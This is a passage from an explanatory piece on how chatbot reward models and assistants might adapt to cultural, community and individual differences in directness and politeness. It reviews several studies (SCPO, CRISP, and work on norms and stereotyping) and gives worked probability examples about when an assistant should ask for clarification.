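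Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the effect of hidden context by dividing the variance of the replies' mean scores by the sum of that variance and the average variance of the scores within each reply. A result of 1 means hidden context has no effect. In preference data that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the measure was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements alone, and 0.53 for both together. The method detected the conflict between the two without using data on which annotators had which instructions.

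A developer can then train the chatbot to avoid replies that some people would strongly dislike by scoring each reply at a low point in the spread instead of at the mean. With the 1st percentile, a second version of the method scored the harmful reply higher for 13% of the prompts designed to trick chatbots, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy at recognising helpful replies was two percentage points lower, at 66%.

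Nobody has shown that the method works as well for tone. A single comparison cannot determine the spread. If 70% of people choose the blunt correction, the formula fits a gap of 0.74 between the means when both standard deviations are 1, and a gap of 1.48 when both are 2. Only comparisons with other replies can help distinguish these two cases.

Caution can also teach a chatbot to give responses that people like less on average. Suppose a blunt correction has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a vague one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their 1st percentiles are about −1.3 and −0.2, so a chatbot trained to maximize the 1st percentile would learn to be vague. Developers can tell from the spread that people disagree about bluntness, but not who dislikes it or whether those people would benefit from a softer correction.

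### A reward model for each country

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each community. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, developed a method called SCPO that starts from a general reward model and adapts it to one country's preference data. It first discards most of the comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the country's participants, because these teach it little about what is distinctive there. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight of

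exp((score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply) / β)

up to a maximum of 1, using the general model's scores. If β is 1 and the general model scored the chosen reply 1 point below the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 0.37. If the gap is 3 points, the weight is 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement is probably a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error or an extreme view.

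They tested the method on seven countries in the PRISM data, using a small and a large reward model. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the reply that participants preferred:

| | Small model, average | Small model, Mexico | Large model, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, unchanged | 58.6% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on all the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
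| SCPO, weighting only | 61.1% | 56.8% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| The same, with adjusted settings | 63.4% | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The largest gain over ordinary training was nearly 7 points, for Mexico with the small model. The average gain was at most 1.3 points with the small model and close to zero with the large one. But the method needed only a third to a half of the training data. Countries needed just over 20 participants to be included, and only 15% of participants were set aside for testing, so some national results may depend on a few people.

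Oh and colleagues report that the comparisons SCPO emphasised often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation. This is encouraging, but it is based on a few examples, and all the data are in English. The weighting could suppress the preferences a community most needs the model to learn. If people in one country strongly dislike a kind of bluntness that the general model strongly favours, SCPO will treat their choices as probable errors. With weighting alone, the small model's preferences matched participants' choices in only 18% of the test comparisons where participants had disagreed with the general model, compared with 27% after ordinary training. Oh and colleagues regard a low figure here as a safeguard against skewed opinions, but this holds only if the general model was right.

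### Rewards for unstated norms

SCPO learns from people's choices, whereas *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from written descriptions of customs. Yuan and colleagues collected about 1,600 norms from existing datasets and had language models write 4,192 everyday situations, set in 19 cultures, that were based on these norms but didn't mention them. Several models proposed what the person in each situation should do, and an AI judge that was given the norm scored the answers from 1 to 5. Yuan and colleagues used these scores to train a reward model that is given only the culture, the situation and the answer.

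In one situation, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell gift, and the norm is to open it straight away. General reward models preferred thanking everyone warmly and saving the gift for later, while CRISP preferred opening it in front of the group.

To test the CRISP reward model, Yuan and colleagues had chatbots write 16 answers to each question and kept the one CRISP scored highest. The AI judge gave these answers an average score of 3.92, compared with 3.60 for answers picked at random and 3.83 for those picked by the best general reward model, which was over 17 times larger. This comparison could favour CRISP because the same judge had scored its training answers. But CRISP also did better than random picks on a separate benchmark (60.2 compared with 56.9), where most of the general reward models did worse than random.

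Training chatbots with CRISP raised their scores by 0.24 to 0.73 points. The improvement came mainly from situations where the chatbots had at first missed the norm. Their answers got worse where they had already identified the norm clearly, although some decline is likely in any group of cases chosen because they began well.

The AI judge's scores agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with one another, but the training preferences reflect how well an answer fits a written rule, not what people in the 19 cultures chose. The rules mostly cover what to do, such as when to open a gift, and are less informative about how an assistant should phrase criticism. Rewarding answers that follow a national norm also penalises people who would rather not follow it. Yuan and colleagues warn against using the model to make assumptions about individuals.

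### Questions, settings and history

An assistant can also deal with ambiguity during the conversation. Take the user who says a draft is "perhaps a little long". With the invented figures used earlier, a direct speaker who says this wants a major cut 17% of the time, and an indirect speaker 60% of the time. If the two kinds of speaker are equally common and the assistant cannot tell them apart, the chance of a major cut is

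(0.05 + 0.30) / (0.30 + 0.50), or about 44%.

The AI's best guess is that the user wants a minor cut, which will be wrong 44% of the time. Asking is worthwhile if the question causes the user less than 44% of the trouble that a wrong edit would. That is probably true for a long report but less likely for a two-line message. The wording of the question also matters, since a polite user may answer "Do you want a big cut?" with "whatever is easiest". Showing the user a lightly trimmed version and one cut by half lets them choose without criticising anything.

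Settings save the user from answering the same question repeatedly. A user could ask the assistant to be blunt, or to treat hints as requests. These need to be separate settings, because somebody who hints may still want blunt replies. Settings let people say for themselves how they communicate, but they help only those who find them, and people often can't describe their own conventions.

A system can instead learn from one person's history. Suppose a user says "perhaps a little long", gets a light trim, and then makes clear that they wanted a major cut. Suppose also that the probability of both wanting a major cut and using that phrase is 0.05 for a direct speaker and 0.30 for an indirect one. If the user was equally likely to be either kind beforehand, the chance that they are indirect rises to 86%, and to 97% after a second such episode.

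This also shows how quickly a person's own behaviour can outweigh a label. If an assistant believes that 70% of people in one country are indirect and 30% in another, then after two episodes like these with a user from each country, it would estimate a 99% chance that the first user is indirect and a 94% chance that the second is.

The calculation depends on the user revealing what they wanted. Someone who quietly finishes the job alone gives the assistant nothing to learn from and may even seem satisfied, so learning from history could work worst for the people who need it most. If the user agrees, an assistant that can see the final document could learn from their edits.

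PAL and VPL are reward models that adapt to individual users. PAL represents each user as a mixture of typical preferences so that it can adapt from a few examples, while VPL summarises each user's preferences in a hidden variable. Oh and colleagues, who describe both methods, note that they have mostly been tested on synthetic data or preferences between images. Like an ordinary reward model, either could treat a habit of expression as a preference.

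### What a country tells you about a person

The main objection to adapting by community is that it can stereotype people. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how models choose between following a cultural norm and allowing someone's personal preference. In one example, a user who values honesty asks whether to correct a co-worker publicly in a place where people expect indirect feedback.

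Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and enforced norms more often in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. They were also stricter with a country's own people than with foreigners. A Japanese user who prefers blunt feedback might therefore get less support for that preference than an American visiting Japan.

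Llama and GPT-5.4 mini most often let people's preferences override the norm, while Mistral nearly always chose the norm, even when both people in the situation preferred to ignore it.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do in a given situation and what would be socially appropriate. The country where the situation took place was the strongest predictor of their answers too, so considering it is not a mistake in itself. But participants agreed with one another least about situations in their own country. People may see more exceptions to norms they know well, while a model that learned those norms from descriptions may have learned only an outsider's version.

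Telling a model to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender did not reliably help. It brought OLMo's and Qwen's rates of allowing preferences closer to people's, but made DeepSeek's less accurate. No model was good at identifying which situations people disagreed about, and the highest correlation was 0.24. The experiment allowed only two answers, so a model could not suggest correcting the co-worker in private, which many people would probably do.

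In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models' answers to questions about values with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, and scored how closely each person agreed with each model. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. This was at least as much as 15 other traits explained together, including education, income, religion and age. Country and the other traits combined explained 28% to 43%.

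When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people, the differences between countries hardly shrank, so country is more than a stand-in for wealth or education. The choice of questions mattered more. On 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models. Even with all 16 pieces of information, more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

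Some of the variation could come from how people use rating scales. If a model always picks the middle of a five-point scale, the study's formula gives someone who answers "agree" a score of 0.8 for that question and someone who answers "strongly agree" 0.6, though they may hold the same opinion. Wightman and colleagues found that extreme answering did not explain their main results, but it could have affected some groups' scores, especially with models that tend to give middle answers, such as Mistral Large.

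These figures measure agreement about values, and manners may vary differently. The direct evidence on manners gives even less reason to rely on nationality, since knowing whether a reader was British or American barely helped predict how they interpreted "quite" or "very".

### Adapt, or read literally and ask

One argument for adapting to a user's community is that every assistant already assumes some convention. An assistant that takes a first refusal at face value, for example, suits some users but misreads an Iranian who is practising taarof. Adapting to the community helps from the first message, when the assistant knows nothing else about the user, but it causes errors if the assistant keeps assuming the community's conventions after the user has shown that they don't fit.

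Adapting to each user avoids most of this stereotyping, but it takes time and requires the company to store information about how people talk. It also doesn't help new users, who may leave before the assistant has learned enough.

The third position is to treat everyone alike, take words literally and ask when in doubt. A literal assistant is predictable and doesn't infer what people mean from where they live. Milli and Dragan's theorem gives this some support, because a literal robot does better in the worst case when the designer doesn't know whether people are teaching. Literal reading is also attractive when acting on a hint would be hard to undo, as with deleting files.

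But a plain manner also has drawbacks. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had 158 people imagine making choices such as ordering a burger and then receive advice from a chatbot. Direct advice made them more resistant and less willing to change their minds than polite advice did, although they found the polite chatbot dull. The direct version gave orders ("You should not use a hosepipe"), so a plain but less bossy assistant might do better.

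An assistant that takes indirect speakers literally often won't know when to ask what they mean. If it assumes that everyone is direct, it will put the risk of a wrong edit at 17% when a user says "perhaps a little long". If asking a question is a quarter as bad as making a wrong edit, the assistant will ask only when it thinks the risk is above 25%. It will therefore go ahead without asking, although an indirect speaker who says this wants a major cut 60% of the time. And if a user says "I'm not sure Priya has seen the new meeting time", the literal meaning contains no request for the assistant to ask about.

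To ask at the right moments, an assistant must allow that anyone might be hinting, but it doesn't need to know the user's country. If one such remark in five is a request, offering to message Priya is worthwhile as long as missing a request is more than five times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. In a community where half of these remarks are requests, missing one need only be more than twice as bad. Information about the community would then affect only how readily the assistant asks, and a user it had misjudged could say no.
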